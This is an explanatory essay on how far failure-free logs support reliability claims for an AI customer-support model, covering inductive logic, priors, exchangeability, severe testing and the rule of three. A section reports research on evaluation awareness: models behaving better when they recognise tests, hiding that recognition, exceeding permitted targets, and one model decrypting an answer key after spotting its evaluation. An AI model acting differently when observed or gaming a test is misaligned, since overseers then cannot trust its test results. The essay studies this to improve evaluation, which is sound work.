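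All these versions give "never fails" a substantial weight at the start. Haldane also gave a formula for other weights, which contains a slip that Wagenmakers and colleagues correct. If w is the prior weight on "never fails", the chance that the next trial fails is (1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)). For 3,000 successes, the results are as follows:

| Prior weight on "never fails" | Its probability after 3,000 successes | Next 3,000 all succeed | Next conversation fails |
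|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 50% | 1 in 3,002 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 50% | 1 in 3,011 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 88% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 98% | 1 in 94,000 |
| 1 in 2 (Haldane) | 99.97% | 99.98% | 1 in 9,000,000 |

Every row uses the same log, but the conclusion depends on how likely the manager thought it was, before seeing the log, that the system never fails. A manager who gave this one chance in a million should be about as cautious as Laplace's rule recommends, while one who gave it an even chance can be almost certain of another quarter without a failure.

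The results also depend on how often the manager thinks the model would fail if it could fail at all. Haldane's spread over all values of θ includes models that fail half the time, or nine times in ten, and successes rule these out very quickly. Much of the support for "never fails" comes from eliminating these models. Suppose she thinks instead that a fallible model from this supplier would have an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a version of the rule for this case, in which 3,000 successes favour "never fails" by a factor of about 4, compared with 3,001 under Haldane's. If the probability of "never fails" starts at one half, it rises only to about 80%.

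A prior probability of one half that a language model never fails seems hard to justify. Lee doubts that even Newton and Einstein gave their own laws a prior that high. The prior probability of "never fails" has the same role as F, the probability that software is fault-free, in the formula of Rushby and colleagues, and the manager still has no obvious source for its value.

### Popper and Miller's objection

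*A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, 1983) claims that successes never give a hypothesis inductive support, even when they raise its probability. It divides the hypothesis h into two claims, "h or e" and "h or not-e", where e is the evidence of the successes. Together, the two claims are logically equivalent to h.

In the example of a single success, the manager gave "never fails" a probability of 1/2 and the first success a probability of 3/4, so the success raised the probability of "never fails" to 2/3.

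- "The model never fails, or the first conversation succeeds" is equivalent here to "the first conversation succeeds". Its probability rises from 3/4 to 1, an increase of 1/4.
- "The model never fails, or the first conversation fails" has a probability of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 at the start. The success removes one of the two ways in which it could have been true, so its probability falls to 2/3, a decrease of 1/12.

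The increase of 1/4 minus the decrease of 1/12 is 1/6, the amount by which the probability of "never fails" rose. Popper and Miller proved that the change in the probability of h is always the sum of the changes in the probabilities of the two claims. They also proved that the probability of "h or not-e" always falls by (1 − P(e))(1 − P(h | e)), which is above zero unless one of those probabilities is 1. They described "h or not-e" as everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. Since the evidence lowers the probability of that part, they concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive".

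Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objected to calling the increase in "h or e" deductive. The evidence entails "h or e", but entailment doesn't come in degrees, and the size of the increase depends on how probable "h or e" was before. He constructed two examples with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In both, the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2. The probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3 in the first example and by 0.1 in the second, so the probability of the hypothesis rises by 0.1 in the first and falls by 0.1 in the second. Since the logic is the same in both, the difference can't be purely deductive.

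The more serious problem is that "h or not-e" may not contain everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* identifies this as the weak point, and quotes Howson and Franklin's 1994 remark that philosophers have "almost uniformly rejected" it. Many consequences of h follow from e and "h or not-e" together, but from neither alone. For example, "the second conversation succeeds" follows from "the model never fails", but not from the first success or from "the model never fails, or the first conversation fails". It goes beyond the first success, yet in Haldane's setup the first success raises its probability from 3/4 to 8/9.

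Popper and Miller conceded that such consequences exist, but replied that their critics should find a better way to describe what goes beyond the evidence. That is a fair request, and some philosophers have tried to meet it, but the manager doesn't need such a description. She wants to know whether the next conversation will go well, and the earlier successes make that more probable under Laplace's or Haldane's assumptions.

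### Doing without a prior

Judging by the table, avoiding priors altogether seems useful. Lee tries to do this with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis were true. His method gives complete confidence that θ = 1 after any unbroken run of successes, even a single success, provided the assumed model of the trials is correct. He shows that this corresponds to a prior equivalent to having already seen one success and no failures.

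Lee's method can't be right as a guide to one particular log. If the support model's true failure probability were 1 in a million, 99.7% of runs of 3,000 conversations would contain no failure, and after each of those runs the method would give complete confidence in a false conclusion. Lee's guarantee concerns what happens as the number of trials keeps growing. Martin and colleagues object similarly to estimating the chance of success by the observed share of successes, here 100%. They say that no finite experience can establish that success is certain, so a method that leads to this conclusion must be flawed.

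Their own proposal uses possibilities instead of probabilities. For each value of θ, they calculate the probability, if that value were true, of getting results that fit it no better than the actual results do. This number is the possibility of that value. A low possibility means the results count against the value, and a possibility of 1 means they don't count against it at all. A claim that covers several values of θ gets the highest possibility among them, not the sum, so a claim can't look well supported just because it combines many weakly supported ones.

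Each claim also has a lower probability, which is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. It measures how far the evidence supports the claim. With ten successes in ten trials, the claim that θ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42 and a lower probability of zero, so the evidence is compatible with the claim but doesn't support it.

For the support model's 3,000 successes, "never fails" has a possibility of 1 but a lower probability of zero, because values of θ just below 1 are also fully possible. The claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 has a lower probability of about 0.95. This seems a sensible way to describe the log, which is good evidence for a low failure rate but doesn't distinguish a perfect model from one that fails extremely rarely.

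Without assuming a prior, the method guarantees that the true value of θ, whatever it is, will receive a possibility of 5% or less in at most 5% of repetitions. Martin and colleagues also derive a single estimate for the next trial, the number with the smallest expected error in the least favourable case. For runs of up to 30 successes, this estimate generally lies between those from the uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior. They also argue that the Popper–Miller argument does not defeat their framework, because "h or not-e" can gain support in it.

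But they still assume that the trials are independent and have a fixed chance of success, which they say means the experiment can't change from one trial to the next. They treat checking this assumption against reality as a separate step and leave it aside. So the manager doesn't have to choose a prior, but still has to assume that the next conversation is like the previous 3,000.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

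It isn't clear what a fixed but unknown chance of success is, or how anyone could tell whether a language model has one. In the 1930s the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that an assessor can get the same results without mentioning unknown chances, by using a symmetry in her own probabilities.

The symmetry is called exchangeability. Suppose the manager considers three conversations, exactly one of which fails. If her probabilities are exchangeable, she thinks it equally likely that the failure comes first, second or third. The same holds for any number of conversations and failures, so the probability she gives a particular sequence of a given length depends only on how many failures it contains.

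Exchangeable trials needn't be independent. Under Laplace's rule, the first trial has a 1/2 probability of success, and the second has a 2/3 probability if the first succeeded, so the first result affects the probability of the second. But the order of the results doesn't change their joint probability. A success followed by a failure has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as a failure followed by a success.

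De Finetti's theorem applies to an infinite sequence of exchangeable trials with two outcomes, and has two parts:

1. The assessor must be certain that the share of successes will settle towards some limit, although she may not know which.
2. Her probability for any sequence of results is the same as if she thought that each trial succeeded independently with a fixed chance θ, and used as her prior for θ her own probabilities for that limit.

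Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. It is as if somebody had picked a coin from a bag of differently weighted coins and then tossed it repeatedly. The assessor learns from experience because each toss gives her evidence about which coin was picked. Under mild conditions on the prior, her estimate of θ approaches the observed share of successes as the tosses accumulate.

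If the manager's probabilities are exchangeable, the theorem also implies that Haldane's weight on θ = 1 is her probability that the model never fails. If θ is only the limit of the share of successes, θ = 1 doesn't by itself guarantee this. A model that failed in its tenth, hundredth and thousandth conversations, and so on, would fail infinitely often, but its share of successes would still tend to 1. Under exchangeability, the patterns in which the model fails at least once and the share still tends to 1 have a total probability of zero.

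No company will have infinitely many conversations, and in a short exchangeable sequence, one outcome can make the same outcome less likely on the next trial. If an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and somebody draws both in turn, the two possible orders are equally likely. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but after a red ball the next one is certain to be black. The problem shrinks if the trials belong to a much longer exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that k trials from an exchangeable sequence of n differ from a mixture of coin tosses by at most 4k/n. For 3,000 conversations out of 1.2 million, the bound is 0.01.

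An assessor can also start from rules about prediction instead of a prior. W. E. Johnson in the 1920s, and later Rudolf Carnap, assumed that the trials are exchangeable, that every finite sequence is possible, and that the probability of an outcome depends only on how many trials there have been and how many had that outcome. If there are at least three possible outcomes, and the assessor learns from experience at all, her probability for outcome j after n trials must be (nⱼ + kⱼ)/(n + k), where nⱼ is the number of times j has occurred, the kⱼ are positive constants and k is their sum. She still has to choose the constants, and general laws still have a probability of zero. Jaakko Hintikka and others let the predictions also depend on how many different outcomes have occurred, which gives a law a positive probability until the first exception.

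### Why exchangeability doesn't justify itself

Wagenmakers and colleagues write that de Finetti's theorem gives a solution to Hume's problem. Schwarz, in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, disagrees. He considers a person convinced from the start that she will see 100 black ravens followed by a white one. After 100 black ravens, she confidently expects a white one. Her probabilities aren't exchangeable, but they are consistent, and she has updated them correctly. Nothing in the probability calculus shows she should have started with different ones.

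Exchangeability alone isn't enough for learning. Schwarz also considers someone who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of black and white for 101 ravens. Her probabilities are exchangeable, because reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. But after seeing 100 black ravens, she still thinks the next is as likely to be white as black. In de Finetti's terms, she puts all her prior weight on θ = 1/2, so no evidence can change her estimate. To learn from successes, an assessor needs both exchangeability and a prior that gives weight to more than one value of θ.

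Schwarz's main opponent is the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argues that weaker symmetries are also enough, and that anybody whose beliefs have them must expect past frequencies to continue. Schwarz agrees but doesn't see why a person's beliefs about black and white should have these symmetries. He suspects Skyrms would say that someone who expects a white raven is irrational only from our point of view, which Schwarz thinks amounts to scepticism about induction.

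Schwarz seems to be right about this. The theorem is valuable because it replaces the vague principle that the future will resemble the past with a precise condition, which an assessor can accept or reject for a particular sequence of trials. But the theorem doesn't give her a reason to accept the condition. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares the prior in induction to the non-logical axioms in deduction, which are the assumptions about a subject that logic doesn't supply. Exchangeability is such an assumption about the support model.

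The assumption of exchangeability can be doubtful even in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Wagenmakers and colleagues report that it has held for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ successes. Under Haldane's rule, this would make the conjecture almost certain. But all the numbers tested are tiny compared with most of those that remain, and someone who thinks that size might matter shouldn't treat tested and untested numbers as exchangeable.

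The manager would have to judge that the 3,000 conversations in the log and the ones still to come are exchangeable. If the company replaces its tariffs on 1 January, they aren't exchangeable, because she should expect more failures after that date. If some conversations in the log had failed, she could check whether the failures were concentrated in a particular month. But all 3,000 succeeded, so every reordering of the outcomes is identical, and she can't tell from the outcomes alone whether the order matters.

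## Different generalisations that fit the same successes

Even if the manager accepts that future conversations will resemble past ones, she still has to say in what respect. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard this is with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before midnight on 31 December this year, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is green, so it is also grue. Enumerative induction leads from these observations to "all emeralds are green" and, by the same steps, to "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, those first observed next year will be blue.

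The same trick works on the support model's log. Call a conversation "clean-for-now" if it is one of the first 3,000 and has no serious failure, or if it comes later and does have one. All 3,000 conversations in the log are clean-for-now. If all future conversations are too, the next one will have a serious failure, such as giving the customer a wrong balance. Nobody would expect this, but the form of the inference doesn't rule it out.

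Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words one starts with. He was replying to the objection that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a time, while "green" needs no such definition. Suppose an object is "bleen" if somebody observes it before t and it is blue, or if nobody observes it before t and it is green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen".

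### Entrenchment, natural kinds and simplicity

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so where the two conflict, we should use "green". This describes how people reason, but doesn't explain why the habit should lead to true predictions. "Green" has a long record of success, but every prediction about emeralds that people made and checked before t would have been just as successful with "grue".

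Entrenchment also helps little in a new field, where the terms have no history of use. Goodman allowed a new term to inherit some entrenchment from older, related terms. For "conversation handled by a language model", the older term could be "conversation handled by a trained clerk" or "output of a computer program", and the choice affects how we expect the model to handle an unusual bill.

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that green things form a natural kind and grue things don't. He thought natural selection had tuned people's innate sense of similarity, because creatures that grouped things badly tended to die before reproducing. But selection has only worked on past cases, so it doesn't answer Hume's question of why we should expect future cases to resemble them. It also only tuned groupings that mattered to our ancestors. Two bills with the same charges in a different layout look like the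 same kind of thing to a person, but a learned system may treat them differently.

The third reply is that "all emeralds are green" is simpler. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the preference for simpler theories to William of Ockham, who advised discarding all but the simplest theory that fits the observations. Epicurus had advised keeping every theory that fits. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but halving its prior for each extra bit in its shortest program. If the shortest program for "grue" is 20 bits longer than the one for "green", "grue" starts out about a million times less probable.

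But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, "green" needs the extra bits. Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough data will outweigh. This holds only when the data favour one hypothesis over the other. Emeralds observed before t fit "green" and "grue" equally well, so until t the choice of language alone determines which of the two the method favours.

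Simplicity still seems the most useful of the three replies, because it at least applies to hypotheses that nobody has used before. It works if the world is simple in the language we happen to use, and the observations so far can't establish that it will stay that way. Norton thinks no general reply is needed, since chemists know what makes emeralds green, but the manager doesn't know anything comparable about her model.

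### White swans in Raleigh

Grue can look like a philosopher's toy, but Popper's point that evidence can't change the ranking of hypotheses that entail it causes similar trouble for ordinary ones. Martin and colleagues illustrate it with a version of one of his examples, set in Raleigh, North Carolina:

- h₁: All swans are white.
- h₂: All swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are all white.

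All the observations take place in Raleigh. To compare the two hypotheses, it is convenient to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

odds of h₁ against h₂ after the evidence = odds before × P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂).

Both hypotheses imply that a swan in Raleigh will be white, so the fraction is 1/1 for each white swan seen there, and the odds don't change. An observer who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of h₂ will still be at 3 to 1 after seeing a million white swans in Raleigh.

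This is easy to miss because the probability of h₁ does go up, which can look like progress towards confirming that all swans are white. Suppose she gives h₁ and h₂ a probability of 10% each, and the other 80% to a third hypothesis, that every swan everywhere has an even chance of being white or black. Ten white swans in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the third hypothesis, so after ten sightings its probability falls to about 0.4%, and h₁ and h₂ each rise to 49.8%. But h₁ will never get above 50%, however long she stays in Raleigh. A white swan in Durham, the next city, would refute h₂ and leave h₁ close to certain, while a black one would refute h₁.

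Popper called the result "shattering". He argued that the same thing happens in serious science, and considered the evidence available in 1917 equally compatible with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation. This is historically doubtful, because Einstein's theory already accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. During an eclipse in 1919, astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the bending that a Newtonian calculation gives, and the results favoured Einstein. More observations on which the two theories agreed, however many, would not have changed the odds between them.

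A trial favours one hypothesis over another if they give its result different probabilities, so "shattering" is too strong if it means that evidence can never do this. But Popper was right that for any hypothesis and any evidence, there is some rival that the evidence can't separate from it. After the swan in Durham, there is still the hypothesis that swans are white wherever anybody has looked and black everywhere else. An observer who rejects it does so because she gave it a low prior, and the replies to Goodman are attempts to say why she should.

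### Variety of evidence and severe tests

Scientists usually think that varied evidence is better than more of the same, and the Raleigh example explains why. Ten white swans from ten countries are better evidence for "all swans are white" than another thousand from Raleigh, because each new country is a place where some rival generalisation that fits the earlier sightings predicts a black swan. Varying a condition adds no support if no plausible rival's predictions depend on it, as with which hat the observer wears.

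Popper said that scientists should put theories through the severest tests they can design. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. But a claim can be false in many ways, and a test may be severe against some of them and useless against others. Observing ten swans in Raleigh is a severe test against the alternative that half of all swans are black, but it is no test against h₂.

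Suppose that none of the 3,000 conversations in the support model's log was about a business tariff. The table compares "the model never fails", which guarantees a log with no failures, with five rival generalisations. Failures are assumed to be independent for the rivals that involve chance.

| Rival hypothesis | Chance of a clean log if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails at random in 1 in 100 conversations | 1 in 12 trillion | More conversations of any kind |
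| It fails at random in 1 in 1,000 conversations | 5% | More conversations of any kind |
| It fails in 1 in 10 Portuguese conversations and no others | 4% | More Portuguese conversations |
| It fails whenever the customer has a business tariff | 100% | A conversation about a business tariff |
| It fails in every conversation after the 3,000th | 100% | The 3,001st conversation |

The thirty Portuguese conversations are about as strong evidence against the third hypothesis as the whole log is against the second. The other 2,970 are no evidence against the third, since it implies that they would all succeed. The log doesn't change the odds against the last two hypotheses, and another 3,000 conversations with household customers wouldn't change the odds against the hypothesis about business tariffs.

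Repeating the same question helps against the first two rivals, where the model fails by chance. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly hundreds of times and then get it wrong. Each repetition is therefore a real trial. If the rival is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, each success multiplies the odds in favour of "never fails" by 1/0.999, and it takes about 693 successes to double them. But if the company has set the model to always give the same answer to the same question, repeating the question adds no evidence.

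So a manager with time for another thousand trials should choose them according to which rivals she still takes seriously. A thousand simple balance questions, all answered successfully, would reduce the odds of the 1-in-1,000 rival by a factor of 2.7. A single success with a business tariff would refute the fourth rival. If she thinks the model may fail in only half of the conversations about business tariffs, ten successes in such conversations would reduce the odds of that rival by a factor of 1,024.

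But she can only design tests against rival generalisations she has thought of. She may list tariffs, languages and types of account, while the model's failures depend on something not on her list, such as a credit note that comes before the charge it refers to. Sampling conversations at random from actual use gives some protection, because it also varies features that nobody listed. These features appear in the sample only in proportion to how often they occur in use, so rare ones will still get few trials or none.

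### No-free-lunch theorems

A learning method also has to choose between rival generalisations, because many patterns fit its training examples and it needs one that also covers new cases. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible pattern is given equal weight, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside the training data. Results of this kind are called "no-free-lunch theorems".

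For example, suppose a system has to say whether a charge is valid, and four kinds of charge were absent from its training data. Each of the four could be valid or invalid, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of right answers, all compatible with the training data. Whatever the system answers, it will get all four right in 1 of the 16 possibilities, three right in 4, two right in 6, one right in 4 and none right in 1. Averaged over the 16 possibilities, it gets two of the four right, the same as tossing a coin. A system built to reverse every pattern in its training data would also average two.

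The usual reply is that the possibilities don't count equally, because most of them lack the kind of pattern found in the tasks people care about. Every learning method that works builds in some assumption, such as that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Rathmanner and Hutter contrast the theorems with Ockham's razor, and Solomonoff's prior is one way to give more weight to worlds with patterns.

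This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make machine learning impossible, but it means that the method supplies part of what the system "learns". If a method assumes that similar bills should get similar answers, the method and the earlier training determine which bills count as similar, and an accountant may group them differently. We can't work out from the theorems how often this goes wrong in practice, because nobody thinks real tasks are drawn evenly from all possible ones.

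### Equal scores and different behaviour

Engineers normally test a learned system on held-out data, examples they kept back from training. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with similar scores on this test can perform differently on other kinds of data. They trained groups of models on the same data with the same method, changing only details such as the random numbers used at the start of training. The image classifiers in a group had almost the same score on ordinary held-out photographs, but their scores differed much more on pixelated ones. The scores of models that graded eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

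D'Amour and colleagues called such a training process underspecified, because the data and the score don't determine which of these models it will produce. The systems in the study are old, and larger models trained on more varied data may not show the same spread. But held-out data from the same source as the training data don't test how a model behaves on data from elsewhere, whatever the model's size.

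Behaviour can also differ despite equal test scores if the test itself changes the behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four openly available language models in English and five Indian languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). They sent each model the same 199 harmful requests in every language, with one of five notes before each request. When the note announced a formal safety evaluation, the models refused about as often in the Indian languages as in English. Compared with a plain prompt, though, the announcement raised refusals by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English.

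So an evaluator who announced the test would have found the models equally cautious in both groups of languages, while one who wrote to them in the ordinary way would have found them less cautious in the Indian languages. This shows the same weakness in a test score as underspecification does, though it isn't underspecification in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, who compared different models. It also suggests a rival hypothesis that is more awkward than the one about business tariffs.

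### Models that recognise tests

The rival hypothesis is that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, its results will match those of a model that behaves well everywhere. The two can behave differently only in real use, which the tests don't cover.

OpenAI tested whether its models, when given a difficult or impossible task, go beyond the target they have permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The improvement is evidence that something changed, but we would see 0% whether Astra respects its limits generally or only when it recognises a test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the general problem, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

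Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers have measured it in several ways, and the results don't agree very well.

The most common way to detect whether a model thinks it is being tested is to look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in its reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that this work found a large increase after reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to improve capabilities, with no training against scheming. It seems that a model can start thinking about tests without being taught to.

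Newer measurements vary a lot with the model and the setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being evaluated "significantly" more than its earlier models did.

The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on whether the evaluator reads the model's full reasoning or a summary of it. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts and 2.6% of their summaries.

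A low rate of such statements may only mean that the model doesn't mention what it has recognised. The best illustration comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two versions of Claude Opus. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report its figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
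| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Somebody who saw only the first row would think the newer model was less aware of tests. For the same reason, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real use, but warns that not mentioning a test isn't evidence that the model is unaware of it.

Asking the model directly gives an estimate of what it can recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. They measured the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript of real use, counting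 ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Transcripts of real use looked more or less like tests depending on which model had written the replies, and this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. This complicates the choice of past cases to compare. Li and colleagues also point out that they measured an ability. A model that can distinguish tests from real use when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not act on the distinction if it does.

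A third approach is to look inside the model. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models and found internal signals in each that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no verbal sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. But when they artificially strengthened the signal, several of the models talked about tests more.

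Donnelly and colleagues examined whether such internal methods can be trusted. They trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then checked three families of methods against the sign, and none could reliably predict it from the model's internal activity. In one of the main set-ups, the model added the sign to 99.7% of questions from a standard exam-style test, but to only 5.0% of harmful requests from a standard safety test and 14.8% of real users' conversations. So this model, at least, was much better at recognising exam-style tests than safety tests, and it sometimes mistook real conversations for tests.

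### What recognition shows about conduct elsewhere

None of these figures measures how a model behaves when it classifies its situation as real use rather than a test. To measure that, researchers have to change how the model classifies the situation while keeping the task the same.

The experiment by Garg and colleagues comes close. Averaged over all six languages, announcing a safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and of harmless ones by 3.9. Without any mention of a test, the models still refused 4.6 points more often when a note said that an AI safety team would review the logged responses than when it said the company logged them to improve its service. But the models were told about the evaluation rather than working it out, and they were fairly small models with no reasoning text. Announcing a safety review might also simply remind models to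 be careful.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal awareness of being evaluated made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to Heidari and colleagues, the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert misconduct, while a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had only a limited effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Anthropic described the effects in both Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 as "only modest". A critic argues in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* that the Opus 4.8 assessment underestimates how aware the model was.

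Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Heidari and colleagues report that, in a set of 1,266 web research questions, Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which evaluation it was in and decrypted the answer key after an honest search had failed. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in use.

If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves badly elsewhere. Someone driving at the speed limit when they notice a speed camera may always drive at the limit. OpenAI similarly says that metagaming, its broader term for a model's reasoning about oversight and feedback from outside the scenario, "does not in itself cause harm".

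The more tests a model recognises as tests, the less a clean test record supports the hypothesis that it behaves well everywhere. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but misbehaves with probability m when it doesn't. If it recognises each test with probability r, the rival hypothesis gives each clean result a probability of 1 − (1 − r)m. When m is 10% and r is 90%, 500 independent clean tests favour "behaves well everywhere" over the rival by about 150 to 1. With the same m, the ratio falls to 1.05 to 1 if r is 99.9%, and if r is 100%, the tests don't favour either hypothesis.

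The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. Scenarios that offer a strong temptation to misbehave may also be the most artificial, in which case the unrecognised tests would mostly be those where even a badly behaved model has nothing to gain. The scores from *EvalDetectBench* can't be used directly as r, since they measure how well a model ranks transcripts when asked to. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

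The manager has better evidence on this point because her 3,000 conversations were with real customers. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would probably have misbehaved in some of them, unless it mistook the customers for testers or had no opportunity to misbehave. Billing questions may offer few opportunities. If the model could only read accounts during those conversations, the log is as consistent with a model that would misuse the power to issue refunds as with one that wouldn't.

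## How many failure-free trials a reliability claim needs

Suppose the manager puts aside the worry about models that recognise tests and treats her 3,000 conversations as i.i.d., though ten conversations with the same customer may not be. Without choosing a prior, she can work out which failure probabilities her clean log counts against:

1. If the failure probability is p, then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
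2. She looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would be surprising. The usual standard for "surprising" is a probability of 5%, so she solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. So p is about 3/n.

For 3,000 conversations, p is about 0.1%, so she can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. To plan a test, she can rearrange the formula to find how many trials she needs. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, she needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

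Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so she would need about 4,600 clean conversations to support the same limit, while her 3,000 support a limit of about 0.15%. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, argue that near-perfect benchmark scores obscure the need to measure whether a language model is 99.9% or 99.999% reliable. By the rule of three, a claim of 99.9% takes 3,000 clean trials and a claim of 99.999% takes 300,000.

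The method also works if one conversation has failed. The manager then looks for the value of p at which n trials would contain at most one failure with a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The solution is np ≈ 4.74. With one failure, she needs about 4,740 conversations to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and if she stops at 3,000 the limit is 1.6 in 1,000. She can't discard the failure and start counting again with the same model, because if she restarts after every failure, she will eventually get 3,000 successes in a row from any model that doesn't fail every time.

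### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains 95% confidence in the same way as the calculation above. If the failure probability were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This limits how often a bad system would pass the test, but people often read it as a 95% probability that the system they tested has a failure probability below the limit. Even *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), which warns engineers against careless use of these statistics, describes 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property.

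The two readings can give very different figures. Suppose 1,000 companies each have their own support model. Fifty of the models fail in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the other 950 in 1 in 1,000, which is just above the limit that a clean log supports. After 3,000 conversations, about 37 of the fifty better models will have a clean log, and so will about 47 of the 950 worse ones. All 84 companies can correctly report 95% confidence in a limit of 0.0998%, but 56% of them have a model that exceeds it. The procedure is still within its 5% error rate, since it misleads only 47 of the 1,000 companies. But all 47 are among the 84 companies with clean logs, the group that the manager's company belongs to.

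She needs a prior to calculate a probability about her own model from the log. The misreading happens to be almost exactly right under the uniform prior behind the rule of succession, because the two methods differ by a single trial, but it is badly wrong under the prior that fits the 1,000 companies.

### One failure in a billion hours

The most quoted reliability requirement for critical computers comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't extravagant, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

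By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 342 years.

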